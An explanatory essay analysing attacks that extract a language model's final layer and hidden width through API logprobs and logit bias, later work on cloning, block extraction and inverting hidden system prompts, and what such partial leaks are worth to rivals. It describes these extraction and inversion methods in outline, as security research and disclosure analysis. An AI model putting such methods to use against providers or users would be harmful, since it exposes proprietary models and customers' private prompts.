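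The outputs could also reveal which of two common kinds of normalization a model used, LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Only LayerNorm first shifts the hidden vector so that its entries average zero. This removes one direction, but a constant that the model adds afterwards usually hides the loss. Carlini and colleagues subtracted the average output from every output, which cancels the constant, and checked whether the count of directions fell by one. It fell by one for ada and babbage, as expected of models closely based on GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm. They couldn't test the gpt-3.5 models because they had already deleted that data.

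Finlayson and colleagues studied a different version of gpt-3.5-turbo, 0125. After checking their method on small Pythia models of known width, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs between February 1 and 19, 2024. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They still guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and because corrupted outputs can only raise the apparent width. If 504 of the outputs were corrupted, a width of 4,096 would look like 4,600.

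The guess is less certain than the measurement. For it to be right, about 8 percent of the outputs would have to be faulty, and many models have widths that are not powers of two. OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and two of the four LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608, which is 9 × 512, would fit the data without any faulty outputs. OpenAI's confirmation doesn't settle the matter, because it covered the withheld widths of other versions of the model. The safest reading is that the width was at most about 4,650.

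### From discovery to disclosure

Carlini and colleagues first thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. In October 2023 they realized it would work on commercial language model APIs, and in November they built a working version. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, and gave them the customary 90 days to respond. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both made it harder to combine logit bias with logprobs, and the researchers then published. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

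Finlayson and colleagues finished collecting their data two weeks before OpenAI's change. Carlini and colleagues cite this independent discovery as evidence that malicious actors were also likely to find the weakness. That seems reasonable because the mathematics is elementary, but the discovery doesn't show that any malicious actor found it.

### Work since 2024

The 2024 attacks use only the logits for the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern across longer stretches of text. They built matrices with one row for each of up to 10,000 prompts. To fill a row, they added many different continuations to the prompt and recorded the model's logits after each one. In the open models they tested, relatively few directions accounted for most of the variation in these matrices. The width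 of the final layer does not explain this pattern, which was absent at the start of training but appeared early on.

The researchers then used the pattern to generate text. They expressed the row of a target prompt as a weighted sum of the rows of unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. They queried the model only on the unrelated prompts and combined its answers with the same weights, which produced coherent continuations of the target prompt. The continuations were closer to the real model's behavior than the outputs of partly trained versions of it.

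Golowich and colleagues also proved that if the pattern held exactly, an algorithm that could query logits could learn the model efficiently, whereas in the worst case no efficient algorithm could do so from samples of its text alone. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops this theory further. Real models fit the pattern only approximately, so the proof does not show that anyone can copy a commercial model this way, but it suggests that logits could be considerably more useful to an imitator than ordinary text. The imitator would get a model that behaves like the original, but would not learn the weights of any of the original's layers.

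Gharami and colleagues' *Clone What You Can't Steal* (2025) combines leaked logits with distillation. This method also produces a substitute model with its own weights and does not recover a second layer of the original.

Khilar addressed the second layer using a toy model of width 64 with a nonlinear block beneath the final layer. Only eight numbers varied in the block's input. Carlini and colleagues' method counted 40 directions and did not reveal this bottleneck. Khilar detected it by examining small neighborhoods of the recovered hidden vectors, within which the vectors varied in only seven or eight independent ways.

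Khilar did not recover the block's weights and argues that doing so is mostly impossible. In the toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the block's first matrix (87.5 percent) could change without affecting any output, because the toy was designed so that its inputs use only 8 of 64 directions. The inputs to a block in a commercial model may use many more, which would leave fewer weights undetermined. A thief who wants a working copy also wouldn't need to recover weights that never affect the output, since any values would do. A better reason to think the deeper layers are safe is that nobody has shown how to find the weights that do affect it. Khilar leaves open whether impossibility can be proved for realistic models.

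None of the experiments described here recovered a second layer from a production model. In January 2025, Carlini still thought it far from obvious how to extend the attack beyond one layer. Researchers have kept working on the problem. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) concerns blocks with smooth activation functions, which the older ReLU attacks could not handle.

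## Whether a single layer is of direct use

The argument that a stolen final layer is nearly useless to a competitor has four premises:

- The layer is a small part of the model.
- The attacker knows it only up to an unknown matrix, called $G$ above.
- It can't predict anything without the layers that come before it.
- A competitor can train a final layer of its own at little extra cost.

If all of these are true, the layer can't improve a rival's product. Neither of the 2024 research groups makes this exact argument, but both reach nearly the same conclusion. Carlini and colleagues were less certain about harm in general, and listed "how hazardous these practical stealing attacks are" as an open question.

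### How much of the model the layer makes up

The largest LLaMA has 65 billion weights. Its final layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 percent of the model. The final layer of the smallest LLaMA is about 2 percent of that model.

The final layer's share of the weights shrinks in larger models because that layer grows in proportion to the model's width, while each of the other layers grows with the square of the width. In a conventional transformer of width $h$, each of the other layers has around $12h^2$ weights. The largest LLaMA is twice as wide as the smallest, so its final layer is twice as big, but the whole model is more than nine times as big. A larger vocabulary increases the final layer's share. With 100,000 tokens, roughly GPT-4's vocabulary, a final layer of width 8,192 would have 819 million entries, a little over 1 percent of a model the size of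 the largest LLaMA.

The share can be much higher in small models. For OpenAI's ada, whose width is 1,024, it would be nearly 15 percent if the model had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 350 million weights in total. The vocabulary size and total weight count are plausible but unconfirmed.

An even smaller model shows why the share of weights leaked is a poor measure of value. Gharami and colleagues worked with distilGPT-2, an open model with six layers and 81 million weights. They also built versions with four to eight layers, and each extra layer added about 7.1 million weights, so six layers account for about 43 million. Most of the other 38 million are in a single table, which the model uses both to read tokens and to score them. Someone who stole only that table would have nearly half of the model's weights but couldn't generate a sentence with it.

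A single layer can also be very useful to a rival that already has the rest of the model. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2021 attack on a fine-tuned version of BERT, an older language model whose original weights are public. The developer had left those weights unchanged and trained only a new final layer, so the attacker could reconstruct the whole model by recovering that layer.

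A leaked layer is of direct use only to a rival that has the other layers, which is probably rare. A company that sells an open model with a private last layer is exposed in this way. A company that retrains the whole of an open model is not, and neither are the leading laboratories, which do not publish the earlier layers of their commercial models.

### Whether a rival could build on the layer

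A rival could work around not knowing the matrix $G$. If it also obtained the earlier layers, it could solve for the true final layer. If it trained its own earlier layers, it could put an extra $h \times h$ matrix in front of the stolen layer and learn its values during training. Gharami and colleagues did not try to find $G$ for their clone and argued that they didn't need it, a premise that is true but adds little to their argument.

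The missing layers matter far more, because they do nearly all the computation behind a prediction. In the earlier toy model of width two, the final layer shows that the third logit is always the first minus the second, but not whether a particular prompt produces logits of 1, 2 and −1 or of 5, 0 and 5. Similarly, a real final layer shows which tokens tend to get similar scores, which every language model has to learn, but not how the model would answer any question.

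The cost of training a final layer is also small. Training uses each weight roughly three times per token: to compute the prediction, to pass the error back to earlier layers, and to calculate how to change the weight. A rival that copied the final layer and kept it fixed would avoid only the third use. If the layer is 0.4 percent of the model, this would save about 0.13 percent of the computation, or about $100,000 on a training run costing $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4.

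This saving is more than the $8,000 that Carlini and colleagues estimated it would cost to extract the final layer of one gpt-3.5-turbo model, so in theory the theft could pay for itself. But the rival would have to give its own model the same width and vocabulary as the provider's. It could also get the same saving for free by copying the final layer of an open-weight model, and that copy would be exact.

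A well-trained final layer might help the rest of a new model learn faster, which would make it worth more than the computation it saves. Gharami and colleagues came closest to testing this. They recovered distilGPT-2's final layer up to $G$, fixed it in place in a new model, and trained the other layers to imitate distilGPT-2's outputs on public text. The attack took less than 24 hours of GPU time. They describe the result as a high-fidelity copy because their six-layer clone's perplexity was only about 7 percent higher than the original's.

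Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. The original model scored 1,826, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1,826 tokens. That is very poor for a model that can write readable English, so the measurement may have been flawed. The copy's score was within 7 percent of the original's, but this is weak evidence that the copy is good.

Gharami and colleagues also didn't train a clone without the stolen layer, so their results can't show whether the layer helped. They assumed that the API returns more logits per query than the model's width, with no rounding or noise. OpenAI's API returned five logprobs, so the reported total of under 10,000 queries would not apply to such a service. The experiment shows that someone can build a model around a recovered layer, but not that a competitor would benefit from doing so.

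### Getting full outputs more cheaply

The better objections to the limited-use argument concern what someone can do to the original model with the layer. One is that the layer makes the model's full outputs much cheaper to collect. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the 4,096 full outputs needed to map the output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512 at early 2024 prices, or 12.5 cents each. These outputs carry the same information as the layer up to $G$. Once a customer has them, each later full output needs only about 4,096 logprobs and costs about half a cent. A million full outputs for distillation would then cost around $5,600 rather than $125,000.

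Finlayson and colleagues estimate the initial cost at $2,724 for an API whose answers vary, as OpenAI's did. Later outputs would also cost more, but the proportional saving would be about the same.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, tested the underlying idea on open Llama models. For each output, they kept a number of logprobs only slightly larger than the model's width. A program trained to recover the prompt from these short lists did slightly better than an earlier program trained on full lists, so the short lists lost little or no useful information. They only estimated the saving for gpt-3.5-turbo.

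A recovered layer could most directly help a competitor distill the model by making full outputs cheaper to collect, but the competitor could also collect them without the layer by paying more. Finlayson and colleagues likewise describe distillation as a known threat that their method only makes more efficient. A discount of more than 95 percent could still decide whether a small company attempts distillation.

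Finlayson and colleagues mention that the mapped output space can also be used to choose each next token in a way that avoids certain errors. This could improve the text a customer gets from the provider's model, but it would not improve a competitor's own model.

### Reconstructing hidden prompts

Full outputs may also expose hidden system prompts. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and Zhao (2023) trained a program to guess a model's prompt from its next-token probabilities. The program recovered, word for word, 27 percent of the prompts given to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights.

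Nazir and colleagues improved on this by using the probabilities from many successive tokens, since some parts of a prompt affect only later parts of the answer. Their program exactly recovered 60 percent of programming requests sent to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17 percent for the best earlier method, which used only text. Their program recovered about 22 percent of those sent to Llama 3.

System prompts were much harder to recover. On two collections of them, the program scored 38 and 34 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. A competitor would learn roughly what the instructions were about but would not get a usable copy.

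The method also doesn't need the recovered layer. The attacker needs to know the width, which determines how many logprobs to collect, and needs a way to collect them. Training the program is the hard part. Nazir and colleagues used 2 million prompts and the probabilities at 16 or more steps for each. Repeating this on gpt-3.5-turbo, at four logprobs per query, would take about 37 billion queries and cost over $180,000 at the prices above. An attacker could instead reuse a program trained on an open model, but this worked badly when Nazir and colleagues moved their program from Llama 2 to a Mistral model. It scored 38 for word overlap on ordinary prompts, while a method that used only text scored 61.

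Attackers who only want the prompt may therefore do better to work directly from the model's written answers. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) presents another method that does this. Customers' hidden prompts could still be exposed even if a provider protected its final layer perfectly.

### Signs of how a provider fine-tunes its models

A customer who recovers the final layer twice, some months apart, can compare the two versions. If the model's answers have changed but the space of possible outputs has not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the whole space has changed, the provider has probably retrained the whole model.

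An intermediate case would arise if a provider fine-tuned the final layer with LoRA, a low-compute method that adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights. The old and new versions of the layer would then differ in only a few directions.

Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated part of this on saved versions of a small open model, Pythia-70M. An output from one version did not fit the output space of the versions saved just before and after it, so the test can detect even a small change to the final layer. They proposed the test for LoRA but did not try it, and had no efficient algorithm for it. Carlini and colleagues suggested that changes in the last layer, or the lack of them, could reveal details of a provider's commercial fine-tuning service, but they did not try this either. Even if these tests worked well, a competitor would learn something about the provider's methods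 but would not get a model it could run.

### Whether the layer helps with later attacks

The most serious possibility is that the final layer is a first step toward stealing the rest of the model. Two papers from August 2026 show that attackers can recover some feed-forward blocks of a transformer if they can query those blocks directly. Feed-forward blocks hold a large fraction of a transformer's weights.

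*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* describes an attack on small image classifiers. The attacker sends a block 8,193 slightly different inputs and measures how its output curves, which reveals the directions of its weights. The researchers then fitted the remaining weights and put the rebuilt block into the original classifier, which gave the same answer as before on more than 92 percent of images.

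In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) attacked a type of block that many current language models use, which multiplies two sets of intermediate results together. They also measured curvature, and compared the block's responses to each input and its exact negative to work out the sizes and signs of the weights. On blocks from six layers of a Qwen model, run at high precision, the typical error of the rebuilt block was below one part in 100,000. In four tests at lower precision, it was 0.3 to 4.6 percent, and none recovered every stored weight.

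*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) is a theoretical paper about recovering the weights of attention, the other main component of a transformer, from a model's outputs. It uses a simplified setting and, by its own account, has no immediate implications.

None of this work shows how to reach an inner block through an ordinary API. Shi and Fu state that deriving a block's responses from the model's final outputs "remains unsolved." A stolen final layer would partly help, because it gives the attacker the last hidden vector, up to $G$. But that vector combines the contributions of every layer, and the attacker would still have to separate out the one they wanted. They also couldn't choose the block's inputs freely, because the earlier layers, which they don't have, produce those inputs.

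## How a partial disclosure narrows a rival's uncertainty

A stolen final layer probably can't improve a rival's model, but the width that comes with it might improve the rival's decisions. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

- The rival did not already know the fact and could not easily have found it another way.
- The fact rules out possibilities that the rival took seriously.
- The rival faces a decision that depends on which possibility is true.
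- The rival can act before the fact goes out of date.

If any of these is false, the leak has no strategic value to that rival. Knowing a model's width does rule out possibilities, and people who think the leak matters usually argue this, but they say much less about which decision it would change.

### Who makes the argument

Carlini and colleagues wrote that the final layer may reveal how a provider's models compare in size. They measured a width of 2,048 for OpenAI's babbage and 1,536 for the later babbage-002. Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices whose size grows with the square of its width. If the two models had the same number of layers and used all their weights for every token, babbage-002 was about 56 percent as large as babbage. A rival might conclude that OpenAI had learned to get similar performance from a smaller model. But if babbage-002 had about 78 percent more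 layers, the two models would be equally large and that conclusion would be wrong.

TweakTown's *Researchers break into OpenAI's and Google's AI models revealing hidden secrets* quotes an email to The Register from Edouard Harris, chief technology officer of the AI security firm Gladstone AI. Harris said that anyone with the weights has the full model, but that the researchers had shown a user could "reconstruct important aspects of the model" without them. His remarks support the view that a fragment can be informative, but they don't identify anything a competitor would do differently after learning the model's width.

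TweakTown also says the researchers withheld the width of gpt-3.5-turbo because bad actors could use it to learn things such as the total parameter count. In a note in their paper, Carlini and colleagues say that OpenAI asked them not to publish the number, and in the main text they say they decided to withhold it "in discussions with OpenAI." Their blog post describes the decision as part of their disclosure agreement. The initiative was probably OpenAI's, but the researchers don't explain what harm the company had in mind.

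The request is good evidence that the width was not public and that OpenAI wanted to keep it private. But asking took almost no effort, so the request only weakly suggests that the width would have helped a competitor. The company may have been thinking of attackers, or of customers who would wonder why they were paying so much for a small model.

OpenAI also doesn't seem to have worried much about its competitor Google learning the width. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI confirmed to the group that its measurements were exactly right. The researchers destroyed their data, but they would still remember a single number. The confirmation only made them more certain of what they had already measured, and they may have promised not to tell their colleagues. Still, OpenAI would probably have refused to confirm the width if it thought the number could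 seriously help Google.

The researchers considered it "not harmful" to publish the widths of the three retired models. This fits the idea that only current facts are useful, though a rival can still learn something about a company's habits from an old model's width.

### From a width to a size

In a dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, each layer has two main parts. The attention part has four tables of $h \times h$ weights, or $4h^2$ in total. The feed-forward part usually has two tables of $h \times 4h$ weights, which adds $8h^2$. A model with $L$ layers therefore has about

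$$N \approx 12\,L\,h^2$$

weights, plus the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. For the smallest LLaMA, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives 6.4 billion. The two token tables add another 0.26 billion, for a total close to the 7 billion in the model's name.

Suppose a rival knows only that a model is dense, with a width between 2,048 and 12,288 and between 24 and 96 layers. Learning the width shrinks the range of possible sizes as follows:

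| What the rival knows or assumes | Possible size |
|---|---|
| Width 2,048 to 12,288, 24 to 96 layers | 1.2 to 174 billion |
| Width 4,096, 24 to 96 layers | 4.8 to 19 billion |
| Width 4,096, 24 to 48 layers | 4.8 to 9.7 billion |
| Width 4,608, 24 to 48 layers | 6.1 to 12 billion |

Before the leak, the largest possible model is 144 times the size of the smallest. Learning the width reduces that ratio to 4. To reduce it to 2, the rival also has to assume that the model isn't unusually deep for its width. Finlayson and colleagues made a similar assumption when they estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters. They argued that any other count would make the model abnormally narrow or wide for its size, and that such models often perform worse.

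An error in the width would matter less than an error in the assumed number of layers. The singular values of gpt-3.5-turbo were also consistent with a width of 4,608, which would raise the estimates by about 27 percent. Doubling the number of layers would double the estimates.

A rival that learned the number of layers could calculate the size of a dense model almost exactly. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 attack by Wei and colleagues that recovered the sizes of all of a model's hidden layers by running on the same server as the model. A rival would have to get its own software onto the provider's machines to do that, which is much harder than buying API access.

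A real competitor would also learn less than the table shows, because few competitors in 2024 would have known so little beforehand. They could see that gpt-3.5-turbo had a low price and answered quickly, which would have been hard to explain if it had 174 billion active weights.

### Why a mixture of experts breaks the inference

In a typical mixture of experts, each layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small network selects which to use for each token. The extra blocks add weights without changing the width.

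A dense model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers has about 6.4 billion weights, with about 2.1 billion in its attention matrices and about 4.3 billion in its feed-forward blocks. If each layer instead has 16 experts and uses one per token, the model still has about 6.4 billion active weights, but its total is about 71 billion. With 8 experts and two in use, about 10.7 billion weights are active out of about 36.5 billion. A customer who analyzed the API's outputs would find a width of 4,096 in all three cases.

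Clark describes DBRX, a mixture-of-experts model that Databricks released in 2024, as having about 132 billion parameters but using only 36 billion at a time. If gpt-3.5-turbo had 7 billion active parameters and the same proportions as DBRX, its total size would be about 26 billion. But its designers might have chosen very different proportions. Even the active size is uncertain, because experts can be larger or smaller than a standard feed-forward block.

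A rival that learns the model's width but doesn't know whether the model is dense can infer something about the number of active parameters, but very little about the total.

### From size to cost and profit

The active size is probably the more useful of the two for estimating what an answer costs. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) argues that providers may have strong commercial reasons to hide model size, because it largely determines how much computation and memory they need to serve customers. Outsiders who don't know the size can't check those needs.

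The calculation is simple if one is willing to make assumptions. Each active weight takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Suppose the provider rents a chip for $2 an hour, the chip does 100 trillion useful operations per second, and customers pay $1 per million tokens. The provider's computing cost and margin would then be:

| Active weights | Computing cost per million tokens | Margin |
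|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $0.08 | 92 percent |
| 36 billion | $0.40 | 60 percent |
| 174 billion | $1.93 | −93 percent |

A competitor thinking of charging $0.70 would want to know which row applies. If the provider's model has 7 billion active weights, the provider can match that price and still make money. If the model has 174 billion, the provider is already losing money and may have to raise its price, so the competitor might do better to wait.

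These costs could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty in size estimates based on price and speed at twofold or more, because they depend on the hardware, how many requests the provider processes together, quantization and the software. The same factors affect estimates of cost based on size. In this example, a twofold error would not change the competitor's conclusion about the smallest model, because a cost of $0.16 still leaves plenty of profit at a price of $0.70.

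The total size also affects the cost, because the provider has to keep every expert in memory. At two bytes per weight, the 71-billion-parameter model above takes up 142 gigabytes, while the dense model with the same active size takes up about 13. A provider with many customers can spread the cost of the extra memory over more requests than one with few.

Training costs are harder to infer. The computation needed to train a model grows with its active size multiplied by the amount of training text. A rival can't tell the amount of text from the model's width, and training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes five times as much computation as training it on 2 trillion. The width also doesn't show how much the developer spent on failed experiments or salaries.

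The most valuable inference may be about methods. Nikolić points out that when a model's size is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it performs well because of better algorithms, better data or more parameters. Clark reported that Databricks' DBRX cost about $10 million to train and roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 achieved that performance with 7 billion active weights, compared with DBRX's 36 billion, it used about a fifth of the computation per token. Databricks would then have had good reason to look for better training methods before building a bigger model.

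This comparison is only suggestive, because the 7 billion is a guess and Clark was comparing DBRX with a GPT-3.5 model from November 2022, which may have been quite different from the gpt-3.5-turbo of 2024. Databricks would also still have had to find the better method, having learned only that one might exist.

### What rivals can find out without the leak

Rivals were estimating the sizes of OpenAI's models well before 2024. Carlini and colleagues cite Gao's 2021 attempt to infer these sizes by comparing the models' benchmark scores with those of models whose sizes were public. They describe their own measurements of ada's and babbage's widths as the first confirmation, and a rival gains less from a confirmation than from a complete surprise.

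By 2026, researchers could also estimate a model's size from only the text it produces, without logprobs. Nikolić's method uses the tendency of larger models to memorize more. He gave models fragments of widely copied texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and counted how often they predicted the next word correctly. To separate memory from general skill, he calculated how much better each model did on famous texts than on obscure ones. He combined hundreds of these measurements into one score per model and fitted a curve relating score to size.

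On 19 dense open models, the fit was close ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 would be perfect). In a separate test for deciding which of two models is larger, about 90 percent of the positive findings were right, and the test detected about 90 percent of the true cases. Nikolić presents the results for closed models as lower bounds. Such bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models that he tested.

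Li's method uses obscure facts, such as the year a small museum opened, because a model has to store them in its weights and can't work them out as it could the answer to an arithmetic problem. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits. Earlier research suggests that a model stores roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model that stored a billion such dates would need at least 4.5 billion parameters.

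Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and used 93 open models to measure how the share of correct answers rises with size. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72 percent of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size and 86 percent were within a factor of three. A model that refuses to answer many questions will look smaller than it is.

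Li's 90 percent prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, so a model estimated at 7 billion parameters could have anywhere from about 2.3 to 21 billion. If a rival knows that the model is dense, the model's width gives a tighter range. For a mixture of experts, Li's method works better than width, because total size predicted factual knowledge better than active size did ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41). A provider that hides its logprobs can therefore still reveal its model's approximate total size by letting the model answer trivia questions.

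This weakens the claim that a rival can learn something from a leaked width that it could not learn otherwise, and it weakens that claim more in 2026 than in 2024. The width would still help a rival that specifically wanted the active size, or that needed an estimate more precise than a factor of three.

### What the fact is worth

A rival can learn a great deal about a model without gaining anything from it. Information theory measures how much someone has learned in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers seemed equally likely. The value of information measures something else, the improvement in the person's decisions:

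$$V = E\left[\max_a U(a,s)\right] - \max_a E\left[U(a,s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the unknown fact, $a$ is an action and $U$ is the payoff. The first term is the average payoff for someone who learns the fact before choosing, and the second is the best average payoff for someone who chooses without knowing it.

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to copy the design of a small model. If the leader's model really is small, the rival gains $10 million by copying. If it isn't, the project fails and the rival loses $6 million. If the rival does nothing, it neither gains nor loses money.

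Suppose a rival would gain $10 million by copying a model if the model is small, and lose $6 million if it is not. A rival that thinks both cases equally likely expects to gain $2 million by copying, so it copies. If it could learn the model's size first, it would copy only when the model was small and would gain $5 million on average, so the information is worth $3 million. A rival that is already 95 percent sure the model is small expects to gain $9.2 million by copying. Knowing the size would raise this to $9.5 million, so the information is worth only $300,000.

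The disclosed fact is worth most when the rival is undecided about whether to copy the design. In this example, copying breaks even when the chance of a small model is 37.5 percent, and at that probability the fact is worth $3.75 million. A rival that would copy the design anyway, perhaps because it can't afford to build anything bigger, gains nothing from the fact.

But a model's width is only partial evidence of its size. Suppose every small model is narrow, and so are half of the large ones because they are mixtures of experts. The rival again starts with a 50 percent chance that the model is small, then measures its width. If the model is wide, the rival drops the project. If it is narrow, the chance that it is small rises to two thirds, and the rival copies it. The measurement saves the rival $6 million in the 25 percent of cases where the model is large and wide, so it is worth $1.5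 million, half as much as knowing the model's size for certain. If all large models were narrow mixtures of experts, the measurement would be worth nothing.

The number of bits is a poor guide to these values. In the earlier table, learning the width alone cuts the range of possible sizes from about seven doublings to two. A rival that thought each doubling equally likely would learn about 1.8 bits, but they are worthless if it would build the same model regardless. Carlini and colleagues' test for whether ada and babbage used LayerNorm or RMSNorm could give a rival up to one bit per model, but both techniques are public and a competent laboratory can try each.

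More precision doesn't always help a rival. Nikolić says of his own estimates that a 30-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model cost about the same to run, and he thinks the differences that matter in practice are around 40 percent and above. A factor-of-two range for the parameter count is therefore almost precise enough for many decisions, and a rival can get one from the model's width if the model is dense and not unusually deep.

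Measuring the width of a gpt-3.5 model cost at most $800. For a rival facing a $10 million decision, the measurement is worth paying for even if it has only a one in a thousand chance of saving the whole amount. So an attempt to steal a width is little evidence that the width is very valuable.

A leak is less useful for decisions that take longer to carry out. A competitor can change its prices within days, but it needs months to train a new model, and by then the leader may have replaced the model that the competitor studied. Finlayson and colleagues note that gpt-3.5-turbo's size and architecture may have changed over time, and suggest repeating the width measurement to find out. Changes in width could be more informative to a competitor than any single measurement. If the provider cut its price and the width fell, the new model was probably smaller. If the width stayed the same after a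 price cut, the provider may have saved money through better software or cheaper hardware, or accepted a lower profit.

### Combining clues

A fact that is worthless by itself can be valuable when combined with another. Suppose the rival in the example thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader's model is small, so it does nothing. Each of two clues always appears when the model is small and appears half the time when it isn't. Seeing one clue raises the rival's estimate to 33 percent, which is still below the 37.5 percent at which copying breaks even, so one clue alone is worth nothing. Seeing both raises the estimate to 50 percent, and the rival copies the design, expecting to gain $2 million. The rival has a 40 percent chance of seeing both clues, so the pair is worth $800,000.

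Knowing a model's width as well as its speed can narrow the range of possible sizes. To generate a token for a single user, a chip has to read all the active weights from memory. A chip that reads 2 trillion bytes per second can read 7 billion two-byte weights about 140 times per second. If a customer observes 140 tokens per second, the model may have 7 billion active weights on one chip, or 28 billion spread over four. The customer can't tell which from the speed alone. But a dense model with 28 billion weights and a width of 4,096 would need about 139 layers, so a customer who also knows the width can probably rule out that model.

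A third explanation is that the provider has quantized the model to one byte per weight and runs 14 billion weights on one chip. The model would then need about 70 layers, which is unusual for that width but harder to dismiss. The customer has narrowed the range but does not have an exact answer.

A rival learns a little more from the vocabulary size. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, each token table has about 410 million weights, which is a noticeable part of a 5-billion-parameter model but a small part of a much larger one. The rival could then use Li's test to get a rough estimate of the total size, which can't be worked out from the speed or the width for a mixture of experts, and use the price to guess the profit margin.

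Additional clues don't always help this much. The example with two clues assumes that they are independent evidence. Price and speed both depend heavily on active size, and also on the same unknown hardware. A rival that has already used the speed learns less from the price than it would have otherwise, and it will become too confident if it treats the two as independent.

### The mosaic theory

American lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory. The legal scholar David Pozen defines it as the idea that pieces of information with little or no use by themselves can become significant in combination. Just Security, an online publication on law and national security, quotes his definition and calls the theory a fundamental principle of intelligence gathering. It is best known for its use in decisions to classify documents or to withhold them from people who request them under the US Freedom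 of Information Act. The US government has used the theory against such requests more often since the attacks of September 11, 2001. As WNYC Studios explained the reasoning, American analysts can work out an adversary's plans from scraps of open information, so the adversary can presumably do the same.

The theory can also support limits on government. Just Security notes that Justices Alito and Sotomayor endorsed some version of it in opinions on surveillance, where they considered how long the monitoring lasted and how much information it collected. A month of someone's movements can reveal a great deal about them, even though a single trip to a doctor may reveal little.

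Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, traced how the government had used the mosaic theory in court. According to the abstract, he considered the theory "essentially valid" but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove, that this conflicted with the text and purpose of FOIA, and that the theory lent itself to abuse and overly broad secrecy. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly finds the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but notes that people usually put it forward as an argument. Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, said in an interview with Defense Media Network that he considers the theory ambiguous enough for the government to use it to justify keeping material secret.

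The mosaic theory is hard to disprove. An agency can claim that an otherwise harmless document would become dangerous when combined with information an adversary might already have. It doesn't have to say what that information is, and the person requesting the document can't show that no such information exists. Since any document could be part of some mosaic, the same claim would justify withholding all of them.

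Defenders of secrecy can reasonably reply that an agency that explained exactly how the pieces fit together would be assembling the mosaic for its adversary. That is a good reason not to explain it in public, but the agency could still explain it to a judge in private. Pozen proposed closer scrutiny by judges, which went against precedent, but he did not want courts to reject the theory altogether.

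FOIA doesn't apply to private companies, so OpenAI can keep a model's width secret without giving a reason. But its explanation for what it left out of the GPT-4 report was about as broad as the claims Pozen criticized, because OpenAI didn't say which facts would be dangerous together.

A provider that wanted to persuade a regulator or researchers that disclosing a detail would help a rival could name the other clues the rival is likely to have, what the rival could infer from them and the detail together, and which decision that would change. This would be fairly easy for the number of layers, because anyone who also knew the width could calculate a dense model's size almost exactly and use it to estimate the provider's costs. Making the same case for the choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm would be much harder.

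## Which other disclosures have helped rivals

No competitor has said that it used the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, so that number is a poor test of whether leaks tell rivals anything they could not have learned otherwise. Since 2023, rivals have had access to much larger disclosures, including the reported design of GPT-4 and millions of answers from Anthropic's models. Most of the evidence about the effects of these disclosures comes from timing, because nobody can observe what a rival would have done without them.

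### The design of GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said nothing about the model's architecture. On June 28, The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reported a claim by George Hotz, founder of the self-driving startup Comma.ai, that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with eight parts of 220 billion parameters each. On July 10, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) gave paying subscribers a more detailed account, and someone soon posted its contents on Twitter.

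In The Decoder's summary of that account, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers. It had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and used two at a time. OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens for around $63 million. OpenAI did not comment on Hotz's claim. The two accounts differ on the number of experts but give almost the same total, since 8 × 220 billion is 1,760 billion and 16 × 111 billion is 1,776 billion. Both may come from the same source, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

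If the figures are right, a rival could learn far more from them than from a model's width. The two experts used for each token have 222 billion weights, an eighth of the weights in all 16. A dense model of the same total size would need about eight times as much computation per token, so training it on the same text would have cost roughly $500 million. A laboratory planning a very large dense model would have had good reason to reconsider.

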